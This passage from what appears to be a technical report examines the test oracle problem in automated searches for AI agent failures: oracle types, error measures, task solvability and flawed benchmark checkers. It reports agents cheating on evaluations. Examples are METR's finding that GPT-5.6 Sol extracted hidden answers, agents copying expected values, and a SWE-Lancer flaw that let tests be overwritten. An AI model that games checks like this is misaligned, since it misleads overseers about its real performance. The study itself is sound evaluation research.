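# The test oracle problem in automated searches for agent failures

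## What a failure search is and why it needs an oracle

An automated failure search tests an AI agent, which consists of a language model that acts in several steps through tools and the program that runs the model. The search repeatedly changes the agent's environment configuration, meaning the data, tool responses, faults and instructions that the agent will meet, and looks for configurations in which the agent fails. A search usually produces more results than anyone wants to read, so an automatic check has to decide whether the agent failed in each run. Software testers call this check an oracle, and the difficulty of getting a reliable one is the test oracle problem.

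Suppose a retail support agent can look up customers and orders, read the shop's refund policy, issue refunds and hand the conversation to a human. A simulated customer asks for a refund on $90 headphones. The search can alter nearly everything around that request. It can edit the customer records so that the headphones arrived 31 days ago instead of 29, or so that two customers share a name. It can inject tool errors, such as a timeout from the payment tool after the money has already gone out. It can also change the policy's wording from "within 30 days of delivery" to "within 30 days of purchase".

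### The search loop

A search repeats four steps until its budget runs out.

1. The search proposes a configuration, say the one with the misleading timeout.
2. The agent works through the task in that configuration. The result is a run, also called a trajectory: the record of the agent's actions and of what it observed after each one.
3. The oracle gives a verdict on the run, failure or no failure.
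4. The search uses the verdict to choose the next configuration. If the agent reacted to the timeout by paying the $90 a second time, the search may keep the timeout and vary the product, the amount or the customer. If the agent checked the payment record first and told the customer that her money was on its way, the search moves on to something else.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, built a search of this kind. It starts from 14 tasks taken from 10 existing benchmarks, and a language model builds new executable tasks out of them. The agent runs three times in each new environment, and a checker returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. When a new sort of failure turns up, the search schedules three "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected trigger and change the domain, the data or the output format. After three sibling attempts in a row it goes back to exploring and picks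 the task category with the fewest accepted tasks so far. Across 22 combinations of model and surrounding program, and 347 generated environments, the search collected 1,244 explained failures. (One bad run can contain several of these, so this is not a count of failed runs.)

Other searches use a graded score to choose what to try next. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a tree search for harmless-looking agent settings that lead the agent into a malicious action. The search keeps an archive of configurations and scores each one by how close it is to eliciting that action.

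In both designs, the oracle's output, or a score that stands in for it, is used both to compile the final list of failures and to direct the search. This is the main difference from an ordinary test suite, where a wrong verdict makes only one line of the results wrong. Suppose the refund checker wrongly flags every run in which the agent offers store credit, which the policy allows. A search that builds three sibling tasks for each new failure will then build three more tasks around store credit, and the checker will probably flag those too.

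### The oracle problem in software testing

The oracle problem is much older than language models. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey of the subject, credits William Howden with introducing the term "test oracle" in 1978. It defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. Formally, an oracle is a partial function from a sequence of stimuli and observations to true or false, where "partial" means that it may be undefined for some sequences. This definition fits agents fairly well, because the survey counts configuration settings and database contents as stimuli. An agent's environment configuration is therefore a stimulus, and a run supplies the observations.

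Elaine Weyuker described the hard case in "On Testing Non-testable Programs" (1982). People write many programs to find answers they don't already know, so a tester has nothing to compare the output with. For this situation, Davis and Weyuker proposed a pseudo-oracle, a second, independently written version of the program whose output should agree with the first. Weyuker also pointed out that a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. The software-testing site DevelopSense illustrates her point with the cosine function. Its values lie between −1 and 1, so a tester can reject 4.2 as the cosine of 72 without working out the correct value. Similarly, a tester can see that a $140 refund on a $90 order is wrong without settling what the customer with the headphones is owed.

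Barr and colleagues complained that nearly four decades of research on generating test inputs had produced large advances, but none that helped anyone check the outputs. Agent testing could develop a similar imbalance, because a language model can now write hundreds of new test environments. Their survey sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 into four groups: 317 on specified oracles, 245 on derived oracles, 76 on implicit oracles, and 56 on handling cases where no automatic oracle exists and a human has to judge.

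A specified oracle judges behaviour against a formal specification or part of one, such as an assertion in the code. For the refund agent, someone could translate the policy into a rule that the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid for it, and a program could check this rule after every step. The rule is precise about what it covers, but it can't detect other failures, such as an agent rudely refusing a valid refund.

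When there is no specification, testers derive an oracle from other sources, such as the documentation, an earlier version of the system or a second implementation. The shop could run last month's release of the agent in the same configuration and compare the two final states of the order database. This assumes that last month's release was right, so the comparison catches only faults introduced since then. Metamorphic relations, which compare two related runs of one system, are also derived oracles.

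An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the task. It flags events that are almost always errors in almost any program, such as crashes. The equivalent for an agent would be a run in which an unhandled exception crashes the surrounding program, or in which the agent calls the same lookup tool until it reaches its step limit.

Finally, the human oracle is a support manager who reads the run and decides whether the agent failed. Barr and colleagues treat a human oracle's time as the scarce resource. They note that people take longer to judge machine-generated test cases because the scenarios look unlike anything they meet in practice. A failure search produces odd scenarios on purpose, so this delay affects it more than most kinds of testing.

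A language model that reads the run and gives a verdict does not fit neatly into this scheme. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles for software. They separate how an oracle reaches its verdict from what could be cited to defend it. A judge that applies the refund policy relies on a specification, while one that is given only the run and asked whether the agent did well relies on what the model learned in training. Mughal and Bilal find no counterpart to this second basis in the older survey. Just over half of the studies they reviewed reach a verdict without any specification. That share may well differ for agent testing, because they excluded work in which the language model is itself the system under test, but the distinction still applies.

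### Why crashes rarely reveal agent failures

Much of the success of automated testing in ordinary software comes from fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program random inputs and waits for it to crash. Fuzzing has a ready-made oracle because, as Barr and colleagues explain, the rule "do not crash" holds over practically all inputs, so the tool can change the input without changing the rule. For a refund agent, whether a $90 refund is correct depends on the delivery date, the order history and the wording of the policy, all of which the search changes. Each new configuration may change the right answer, so the oracle has to be updated to match.

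Agents also fail without raising an error. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, contrast them with traditional programs, which throw an exception at the point of failure; an agent can make a bad decision early and carry on to a wrong or unsafe result many steps later. If the refund agent picks the wrong one of two customers who share a name, every tool call still succeeds. The payment goes through, the database accepts the entry and the agent writes a friendly closing message, so the log looks exactly like that of a good run. Conversely, a log full of errors may come from a run in which the agent did excellent work handling errors that the search injected. A crash check takes almost no effort and is worth having, but it will miss most of the failures the shop cares about.

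Recording one good run and flagging every run that departs from it doesn't work as a replacement, because an agent can do the job properly in many ways. It may ask for the order number first or search by email address, and where the policy leaves a choice it may offer a refund or store credit. Huo and colleagues call correctness in such systems "distributional rather than point-valued." An oracle has to accept this legitimate variation and still catch the real failures. A looser comparison flags fewer good runs but misses more failures.

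The same agent behaves differently from one run to the next even when its configuration is fixed. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) point out that setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model's output repeatable, does not fully solve this. They distinguish an atomic oracle, which judges a single run, from an aggregated oracle, which combines the verdicts on several runs under the same conditions. How to combine the verdicts depends on the requirement. If the output must follow a certain file format, one violation in any run is enough to fail. For politeness, a majority of good runs may be enough. "Never pay twice" is a strict requirement, like the file format. None of the three open-source testing tools they examined could aggregate repeated runs of one input; each run counted as a separate result. For a search,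 a flagged run and a bad configuration are therefore different findings. One double payment in three runs proves that the agent can make this mistake, but is weak evidence of how often it will.

The last difficulty is that the task itself may be invalid. To test a bare language model, it may be enough to have a question, a reference answer and a way to compare the model's answer with the reference. Huang and colleagues observe that a test for an agent also needs a working environment in which actions have effects, a task that can be solved there, and a checker that looks at the required outcome. A program that generates hundreds of such tests will get some wrong. It might delete the order the customer is asking about while the checker still expects a refund on it, or reword the policy to exclude headphones without updating the checker. No agent could honestly pass the first test, and an agent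 that follows the policy would fail the second. Huang and colleagues therefore accept a generated task only if a known solution passes the checker and a run with no actions fails. They also review the task's requirements, and this review caught invalid tests that had passed the execution checks.

### Verdict and truth

All of these problems cause the oracle either to flag a run in which the agent did not fail or to pass a run in which it did. A two-by-two table shows both errors, using invented numbers for 200 runs of the refund agent. "Positive" means "flagged as a failure", just as a positive medical test suggests that the disease is present.

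| | The agent failed | The agent did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle flags the run (positive) | real failure found: 18 | spurious failure: 9 |
| Oracle passes the run (negative) | missed failure: 2 | correct pass: 171 |

Three measures follow from the table.

- Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the oracle flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of runs without a failure that the oracle passes: 171 of 180, or 95%.
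- Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real failures: 18 of 27, or 67%.

The oracle in the table has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, yet a third of the failures it reports are spurious. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one column, while precision is calculated from the top row, so it also depends on how common real failures are among the runs.

Many authors label results the opposite way from this report. The checker of Huang and colleagues returns 1 for success, and the oracle of Barr and colleagues returns true for acceptable behaviour. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, which in this report's terms is a sensitivity of 100%. They call it complete if it accepts everything that is correct, which is a specificity of 100%. They say an oracle cannot, in general, be both.

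Some of the spurious failures in the top right cell occur because the oracle misjudged the run, and others because the task was broken. For example, if a task asks for a refund on an order that has been deleted, the checker correctly reports that the database contains no refund, but the agent did nothing wrong. Specificity computed over the runs of a search therefore depends on both the oracle and the generated tasks, and an oracle with high specificity on carefully built tasks can have much lower specificity on generated ones.

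Filling in the table requires knowing whether each run really failed. Barr and colleagues model this knowledge as a ground-truth oracle that always gives the right answer, and they say nobody can have it outside trivial cases. In practice, careful human reading stands in for it. Precision takes much less extra work to estimate than sensitivity, because someone will want to read the 27 flagged runs anyway, while the two missed failures are among the 173 runs that the search's oracle passed.

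## Defining a failure and checking that the task can be solved

The number of real failures in such a table depends on what the tester counts as a failure. Suppose the refund agent pays the $90 to the right customer but skips the identity check that the shop's policy requires. A checker that compares the order database with the expected result will pass this run, but a compliance officer would fail it. Testers have to settle cases like this before they write an oracle, because the answer determines what the oracle has to check.

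### Kinds of failure

For the refund agent, at least four kinds of event could count:

- **Unfinished task.** The shop owes the customer $90 and the run ends without a refund.
- **Broken rule.** The refund goes through, but the agent never checked who was asking.
- **Harmful side effect.** The refund is correct, but along the way the agent cancels another of the customer's orders.
- **Cheated success.** The agent finds a file with the values the checker expects and copies them into the database without paying anyone.

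Agents often break rules while reaching a correct result. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined successful runs on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. A language-model judge checked each run on six points, including whether the agent's actions followed the policy and whether it had done what it told the customer it had done. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the successes failed on at least one point. In the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% against 61%), but Kimi led by 27% to 16% when only fully compliant successes counted. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks and agreed with the judge on about 19 in 20. They acknowledge that their definition ignores severity, so an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as a forbidden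 refund does.

With side effects, the tester also has to decide whether accidents count. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, built a search that rewrites harmless instructions for computer-operating agents until an agent does something unsafe. They count only harm that the agent works towards deliberately, such as when an agent asked to set up one restricted account turns on password logins for the whole system because it wrongly believes the task requires this. They don't count an agent that means to click "Save" but clicks "Delete", because they expect more capable models to stop making such slips. They use the agent's written reasoning to distinguish deliberate harm from accidents, though they admit it is an imperfect guide. The distinction makes sense for research into how agents interpret their users' intentions, but a shop that has lost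 an order record will probably want to count both.

Cheating can affect the result even more. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and published the results in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, to improve the score. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent program. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

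METR summarises a model's performance as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It calculated this figure in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
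| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model and the runs are the same. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Discarding the disputed runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

A failure search that relies only on the task checker will miss successful cheating, because the cheat satisfies the checker. To count cheating as a failure, the tester needs a way to examine how the agent got its result. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a search that varies the instructions may also change the cheating rate.

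### When the search breaks the task

A search that keeps the configurations with the most failures will tend to drift towards impossible tasks. Suppose the refund agent fails in three runs out of ten when two customers share a name, and in all ten when the payment tool never responds. The search would favour the case with the unresponsive payment tool because its failure rate is higher. Those ten runs show nothing about the refund agent, because no agent could have paid the refund.

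The problem also occurs in ordinary software testing. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) deals with tests that fail because their inputs are invalid or unrealistic and proposes learning rules that describe those inputs. For the refund agent, such a rule might be "the payment tool is down for the whole run".

An impossible task can still be a useful test if the tester changes the requirement. If the payment tool is down, for example, a good agent tells the customer that the refund hasn't gone through or hands the conversation to a human, and an agent that claims to have issued it has failed. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) takes this approach. It replaces normal tool responses with errors, misleading instructions or huge volumes of text, then regenerates both the expected sequence of actions and the evaluation criteria. The new criteria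 can also be wrong. Alternatively, the tester can keep the original goal and check that it is still achievable.

### Using a planner to check solvability

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that gives each configuration to a second solver to check whether the task can be solved. AIProbe tests agents that play simple games or steer simulated aircraft. These agents either learned by trial and error or plan from a model of their surroundings, and none is a language model.

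1. A tester lists the adjustable attributes of the environment and the values each may take. AIProbe divides each range into equal slices and samples from every slice, so that the configurations cover the whole range. It then generates tasks, each with a start and a goal.
2. A planner looks for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal safely. It has the same actions available as the agent but uses none of the agent's training or internal model. It tries sequences in a simulator and backs up when one leads to a forbidden state.
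3. The agent attempts the tasks that the planner solved. If it fails one, AIProbe records an agent error. If the planner found no solution, AIProbe records an environment error instead.

In a grid world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping on lava, an agent with an accurate model of the grid failed in an average of 6,815 out of 10,000 configurations, and the planner classed all of those tasks as unsolvable. A check that tested only whether the agent reached the goal would have reported 6,815 spurious failures. When Mehta and colleagues removed the information about lava from the agent's model, the agent failed in about 2,138 of the 3,185 solvable configurations, and those failures were real agent errors.

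The planner does not always reach an answer. With a limit of 30 minutes per configuration, it classified 10,000 configurations in each of four domains as follows.

| Domain | Solvable | Unsolvable | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9,977 | 22 | 1 |
| Cooperative navigation | 9,939 | 34 | 27 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,472 | 817 | 7,711 |
| Lava grid | 3,062 | 6,938 | 0 |

In the game Flappy Bird, more than three quarters of the configurations remain undecided. The share of unsolvable configurations could be anywhere from 8%, if all the undecided ones are solvable, to 85%, if none are. Giving the planner more time barely helped. In separate runs with a 90-minute limit, it still timed out on about 7,700 configurations.

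If the agent fails in a configuration where the planner timed out, the tester can't tell whether the agent is at fault or the task is unsolvable. Counting the timeouts as agent failures reintroduces spurious failures, and counting them as unsolvable discards real ones. Dropping them leaves only the tasks that the planner could settle quickly, which may well be easier for the agent too. It's safer to report the timeouts as a separate category.

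A "solvable" verdict is also better founded than an "unsolvable" one. A plan that works in the simulator proves that the task can be done, at least if the simulator behaves the same way every time. AIProbe's planner samples a limited number of action sequences to a limited depth, so its failure to find a plan is much weaker evidence that none exists. Mehta and colleagues follow up such cases with a breadth-first search, which tries every possible action sequence, shortest first. But when they ran breadth-first search on its own in Flappy Bird, it could classify only 20 configurations as unsolvable before the time limit, so it is unclear how firmly AIProbe established the 817 it classified as unsolvable.

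A test can still be unfair when a plan has been proven to solve the task, because the planner can back up after a mistake and the agent can't undo its actions. In the refund task, a planner could try paying each of the two customers who share a name and keep whichever payment satisfied the checker. If nothing in the conversation or the records shows which customer is asking, the agent can only guess.

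### Solvability for language-model agents

AIProbe's method does not carry over directly to language-model agents. Its planner needs the same actions to have the same effects, so Mehta and colleagues had to leave out of this analysis a fifth domain, a walking robot whose physics simulator is not fully repeatable. A simulated customer played by a language model is even less repeatable, and an agent that can send any message has far too many possible actions to search.

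Test builders therefore usually start from a solution they already have. Huang and colleagues, for example, require that a reference solution pass the checker. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) makes customer-service tasks progressively harder and checks them with a verifier agent. This agent receives hints based on the correct tool calls but still has to base each decision on the conversation. If it can't finish a task even with the hints, the task is probably flawed.

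Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, apply a longer series of checks to agents that work through a computer's command line. They take a task that a model has solved and change the environment to break an assumption that the solution depended on. For example, they may make the folder where the solution saves its output read-only. The instructions and the checker stay the same. They keep the changed task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution passes, and a strong model, GPT-5.5, solves it at least once in several attempts. They also analyse the successful runs to confirm that the model noticed the change and dealt with it without cheating.

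Requiring a success from a real model is stricter than requiring a reference solution, because the model has to work from the same information as the agent under test. Huang and colleagues built candidate tasks in 1,451 rounds, and in 220 of them their reviewer found that the instructions left out a rule needed to solve the task. A reference solution written by someone who knows the rule can pass anyway. But the stricter requirement also removes every task that can be solved but not by GPT-5.5, so the search can't find weaknesses that the strongest available models share. It may also make GPT-5.5 look stronger than it is when Singh and colleagues compare it with six other models.

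### Chance failures and caused failures

A failure can be real, and occur on a solvable task, without being caused by anything the search changed. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of its runs whatever the configuration, and a search runs it once in each of 1,000 configurations that differ only in irrelevant details, such as the customer's name. The search will find about 100 failures. A perfect oracle would confirm all of them, but an engineer who looked for the cause in the customer names would not find it there.

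Variation on this scale is realistic. GPT-5 attempted each retail task four times in the τ-bench runs that Cao and colleagues analysed. It succeeded at least once on 92% of the tasks but all four times on only 58%. On the other 34%, it passed some attempts and failed others, so a single run could have gone either way. Some of this variation comes from the simulated customer, which is also a language model.

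Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 configurations contain a misleading timeout that raises the failure rate from 10% to 40%, while the other 950 still fail 10% of the time. Running each configuration once gives about 115 reported failures. Only about 20 of them come from configurations with the timeout, and about 5 of those 20 would have happened without it.

The remedy is to define failure for a configuration as well as for a run. Write p(c) for the probability that the agent fails in configuration c, and p(c₀) for the same probability in the original, unchanged configuration. A tester can then say that c is a failing configuration if

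- p(c) is above a fixed threshold, say 20%, or
- p(c) − p(c₀) is above a fixed margin, say 10 percentage points.

A threshold suits a shop that wants to know whether the agent is good enough to use. For double payments, the threshold might be close to zero, whatever the cause. A comparison with the baseline suits an engineer who wants to know which change made the agent worse. If an agent fails 60% of the time in every configuration, all of them exceed a 20% threshold, but the comparison correctly flags none. Both definitions require repeated runs, and detecting a smaller difference takes more runs.

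Singh and colleagues use the baseline comparison, and their results show why the baseline needs to be reported. On one set of tasks, changing the environment lowered Kimi-2.6's success rate from 73.8% to 61.4% and Mistral-Large-3's from 21.1% to 6.9%. The drops are similar in percentage points (12 and 14), but Kimi-2.6 lost about a sixth of its successes and Mistral-Large-3 lost about two thirds.

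A single passing run before the change and a single failing run after it are weak evidence that the change caused the failure. An agent with a constant 10% failure rate will produce this pattern in 9% of such pairs (0.9 × 0.1). Reading the runs can provide stronger evidence. If the agent's answer contains a wrong figure that the search planted, for example, the failure is unlikely to be due to chance. *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports an audit of 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved a clean task and failed the altered version. It attributes the failures largely to agents that rarely questioned the altered inputs and often passed on corrupted information unchecked.

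### What the failures are for

How good the oracle needs to be depends on what people will do with the results. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding any failure in a computer-controlled physical system, finding the most likely one and estimating the probability of failure. Anthropic splits similar work between two tools. Petri explores many kinds of behaviour and picks out the most concerning conversations for humans to read. Bloom, as Anthropic describes it, takes one behaviour and generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs.

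If the aim is to collect leads for engineers, the oracle can be useful even if it makes quite a lot of mistakes. Someone will read each flagged run, so a spurious failure only takes time to read, and a missed failure matters little if the same weakness turns up in another run. The oracle from the earlier table, with 18 real failures among 27 flagged runs, would work well here. For rare and expensive failures such as double payments, the shop might accept far more spurious reports to miss fewer real ones.

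Estimating a failure rate is more demanding, because both kinds of error distort the estimate. The same oracle flags 13.5% of runs when the true failure rate is 10%. The tester can correct for this if they know the error rates well enough. They also have to state which configurations the rate refers to and how common each is in practice. A search doesn't sample them in those proportions. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that searches for individual failures tend to converge on a single one, such as the most likely or the most severe. The share of failures in such a search depends mostly on which configurations it tried most often.

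When comparing agents, the most important requirement is that the oracle's error rates are the same for each agent. Suppose two agents both fail in 10% of runs, and the oracle catches 90% of real failures for each. It wrongly flags 5% of the first agent's good runs but 15% of the second's, because the second agent often offers store credit. The reported failure rates are then 13.5% and 22.5%, and the difference comes entirely from the oracle's unequal errors. If the oracle wrongly flagged 15% of good runs for both agents, it would make more mistakes but correctly show a tie.

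Comparing agents also requires testing them on the same configurations. Huang and colleagues warn that their search counts are not matched comparisons, because each search adapts to the agent it tests. Their search collected 87 explained failures from Kimi K3, the fifth-highest count among the 22 combinations of model and surrounding program. But when they ran agents on the same five environments, 18 times each, Kimi K3 had the lowest failure rate, at 22%. The exact order is uncertain with so few runs, and they had chosen environments that separated the agents well, but the search counts alone would have suggested that Kimi K3 was one of the more failure-prone agents.

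## Checking the end result of a task

A task checker is code that compares the end result of a run with what the task required. Someone works out once how the database, files or web page should look at the end, and a program repeats the comparison after every run. Each comparison takes almost no compute, which suits a search that runs an agent thousands of times. But the verdict is reliable only if the expected result is correct, and a search keeps changing the data that the expected result depends on.

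### How τ-bench scores a run

τ-bench, the benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, gives every task a reference solution: a list of tool calls that does what the customer wants within the policy. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes how the scoring function uses that list.

1. When the conversation ends, the function computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the database as the agent left it.
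2. It resets the database to its starting state and replays the reference tool calls.
3. It computes a second hash and compares the two. If any field differs, the hashes differ.
4. It searches the agent's replies for any strings that the task requires.

A run passes only if the hashes match and every required string is present. For the headphones, the reference solution might contain one call that changes the database, a $90 refund on the order, and the required string might be "90", so that the agent has to tell the customer the amount. (The function never restores the agent's version of the database afterwards, which, as Chen found, misleads any program that reads it later.)

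Lookups don't change the database, so this design lets the agent choose how to do the task. For the same reason, the checker misses the skipped identity check. It compares the whole database, so it does detect if the agent cancels another of the customer's orders.

The design also assumes that each task has exactly one correct final database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) accepted this assumption when they assessed τ-bench in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. But *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese benchmark of the same type, reports that τ-bench, even after revisions, still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no single fixed answer.

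### Test suites and page checks

For a coding agent, the end result is a changed code base. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench check it by running the code, because a line-by-line comparison with the reference solution would reject nearly every good fix. Two programmers rarely write the same code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. Each problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects and has two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes before and after the fix, to show that nothing else broke. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests, and its code has to pass all of them.

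For an agent that operates a computer, the checker inspects files, settings or web pages after the agent finishes. OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, often finds the relevant part of a web page by its HTML class or position in the page's structure and then reads its contents.

### Good runs that the checker rejects

Some checkers accept only one of several correct results. In BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries, one task is to find details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one of them. Zhu and colleagues regard both queries as correct, but the checker compares the agent's output with the output of a single stored query.

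Coding tests can be just as narrow. In a SWE-bench problem from the pylint project, the original programmer added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The issue never mentions the name, so a working fix that gives the function a different name fails with an import error.

A checker can also fail an agent for leaving out work that nobody asked for. A programmer on the sympy project fixed three issues in one change. The SWE-bench problem built from that change describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three. In its own runs, OpenAI often saw models make the described fix correctly and then fail the tests for the other two issues. The refund checker would have the same fault if the employee who recorded the reference solution had happened to add a note to the customer's file, because every agent that didn't add the note would fail.

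Text matching causes more trouble. An agent that writes "ninety dollars" fails a check for "90". Chen points out that string matching depends on the language of the conversation, while database comparison does not. A failure search that varies the customer's language could therefore find many "failures" in which the agent gave the right answer in Spanish. Strict matching is fair if the instructions state the format, and Zhu and colleagues count a breach of a stated format as a true failure.

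### Bad runs that the checker passes

τ-bench includes requests that the agent ought to refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database is then the unchanged one, and an agent that does nothing leaves it unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A real agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, so doing nothing beat it.

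They also tried an agent that outputs all the data it can find. Its pass rates were 40% and 9.6%, slightly higher because some tasks require only a piece of text from the database, which this agent's reply includes. A short required string can also match by accident. For example, "90" appears in the order number 49017.

Null runs like these are easy to carry out, but of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA had published the score of a trivial method. Their checklist has two main criteria. Outcome validity means that passing the check shows that the agent completed the task, and task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Seven benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity.

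Some of the flaws allow an agent to cheat. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP file that the agent could reach. Listing or overwriting the file's contents doesn't require the password, so an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Other checkers look for a sign of success that can also appear when the agent has failed. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes, looked for the command SLEEP in the database log as evidence of one kind of attack. The command appeared in the log even if the database never executed it, and Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

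Incomplete tests can miss failures even when an agent doesn't cheat. KernelBench tests GPU programs on random numbers, but it never varies the input's shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues generated more tests for an existing collection of these programs and concluded that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

A checker that looks only at the fields the task was meant to change will miss damage elsewhere. OSWorld and WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, both check in this way, so an agent could complete the task, delete something unrelated and still pass. The checklist recommends also comparing state unrelated to the task, though the checker may then flag harmless differences. Huang and colleagues describe a group of 11 failures in which the checker rejected the work because a run had left a generated or modified file outside the permitted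 place. These are real failures if the instructions were clear about where files may go, but otherwise the checker is too strict.

### When the search changes the right answer

In an ordinary benchmark, a tester can find such errors and fix them once. A failure search can introduce new errors into a task whose checker was correct, because the search changes the task's configuration and the expected result was defined for the original one.

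In the headphones example, the stored answer is a $90 refund on the order. If the search edits the order so that the customer paid $75, the checker still compares the refund with $90. It flags an agent that reads the record and correctly refunds $75. It passes an agent that refunds $90, perhaps because the customer mentioned that price, even though this agent overpays by $15.

Suppose a search runs the agent once in each of 1,000 configurations and changes the price in 100 of them. The agent fails in 5% of runs, always by not paying at all, and the checker's only flaw is that it still expects the old price. In the 900 configurations with the old price, it flags 45 runs, all of them real failures. In the other 100, it flags every run, but only 5 are real failures. The search therefore reports 145 failures, of which 50 are real, so precision falls from 100% to 34%. The reported failure rate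 is 100% for changed prices and 5% elsewhere, and an engineer might well conclude that the agent can't handle price changes.

Replaying the reference solution, as τ-bench does, solves part of the problem. If the refund tool takes only an order number and looks up the amount itself, a replay in the edited database produces a $75 refund and the expected state is correct. If the reference call contains the amount, the replay still refunds $90, which is wrong. The required string "90" is out of date in both cases.

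Replaying the reference solution can't help when the search changes what the agent should decide. If the headphones arrived 31 days ago instead of 29, the policy rules out a refund, but the reference solution still pays one. The checker then flags agents that follow the policy and passes agents that break it. If the expected result is corrected to "no change", an agent that crashes at the first step will pass, which is the same weakness the do-nothing agent exposed. The checker therefore also needs evidence that the agent properly refused the refund, such as a reply that gives the reason.

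Expected results can become outdated even when no automated search is involved. OSWorld's Chrome tasks rely on live websites, which their owners kept redesigning. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked. The changes lowered the best open-source agent's measured success rate on these tasks by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the agent apparently completed all the broken tasks without getting credit.

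### Keeping the expected result correct

The most direct remedy is to compute the expected result afresh for every configuration. For the refund, a short function would do:

- If at most 30 days have passed since delivery, the correct refund is the price paid minus any earlier refunds on the order.
- Otherwise, the correct refund is zero.

The search can now vary prices and dates freely, including around the 30-day limit, where mistakes are likely. But the function is a second implementation of the refund policy, and it can also contain mistakes. If its author writes "fewer than 30 days", the function will wrongly report every correct refund on day 30 as a failure, and a search that concentrates on the boundary will find many of these. The function also becomes incorrect if the search rewrites the policy to count days from "purchase" instead of "delivery". A language model could rewrite the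 function each time, but if the same model wrote the new policy, it may misread both in the same way.

Alternatively, the tester can allow only changes that don't affect the right answer. Huang and colleagues build new tests from benchmark tasks this way, changing the setting or the practical demands of the work but keeping the question and the required outcome. For the refund agent, the search might add unrelated orders to the customer's account or inject a timeout from which the agent can recover. The stored answer stays valid, but the search can never reveal that the agent miscalculates refunds on discounted orders. Someone also has to check that the permitted changes are harmless. A seemingly irrelevant detail, such as a second customer with the same name, may mean that the agent should ask a question before paying the refund.

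The tester can also compare only the fields that the change cannot affect. After a price change, the checker would still verify that the agent issued exactly one refund, for the right order and to the original payment card, but would ignore the amount. This avoids the spurious failures but misses runs in which only the amount is wrong. The table compares the verdicts after the search has lowered the price to $75.

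| What the agent does | Correct verdict | Stored answer of $90 | Recomputed answer of $75 | Amount ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds $75 | pass | **flag** | pass | pass |
| Refunds $90 | flag | **pass** | flag | **pass** |
| Refunds nothing | flag | flag | flag | flag |

The verdicts in bold are wrong. Recomputing is best when the rule is simple enough to program, which is probably true of most amounts and dates. For changes to the wording of a policy or to a customer's story, it's usually safer to restrict the search. Ignoring fields makes most sense when the search is for another kind of failure, such as double payments, where the amount hardly matters.

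### The SWE-bench audits

The best evidence on how often checkers are wrong comes from coding, and it concerns tests that experts had already examined. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

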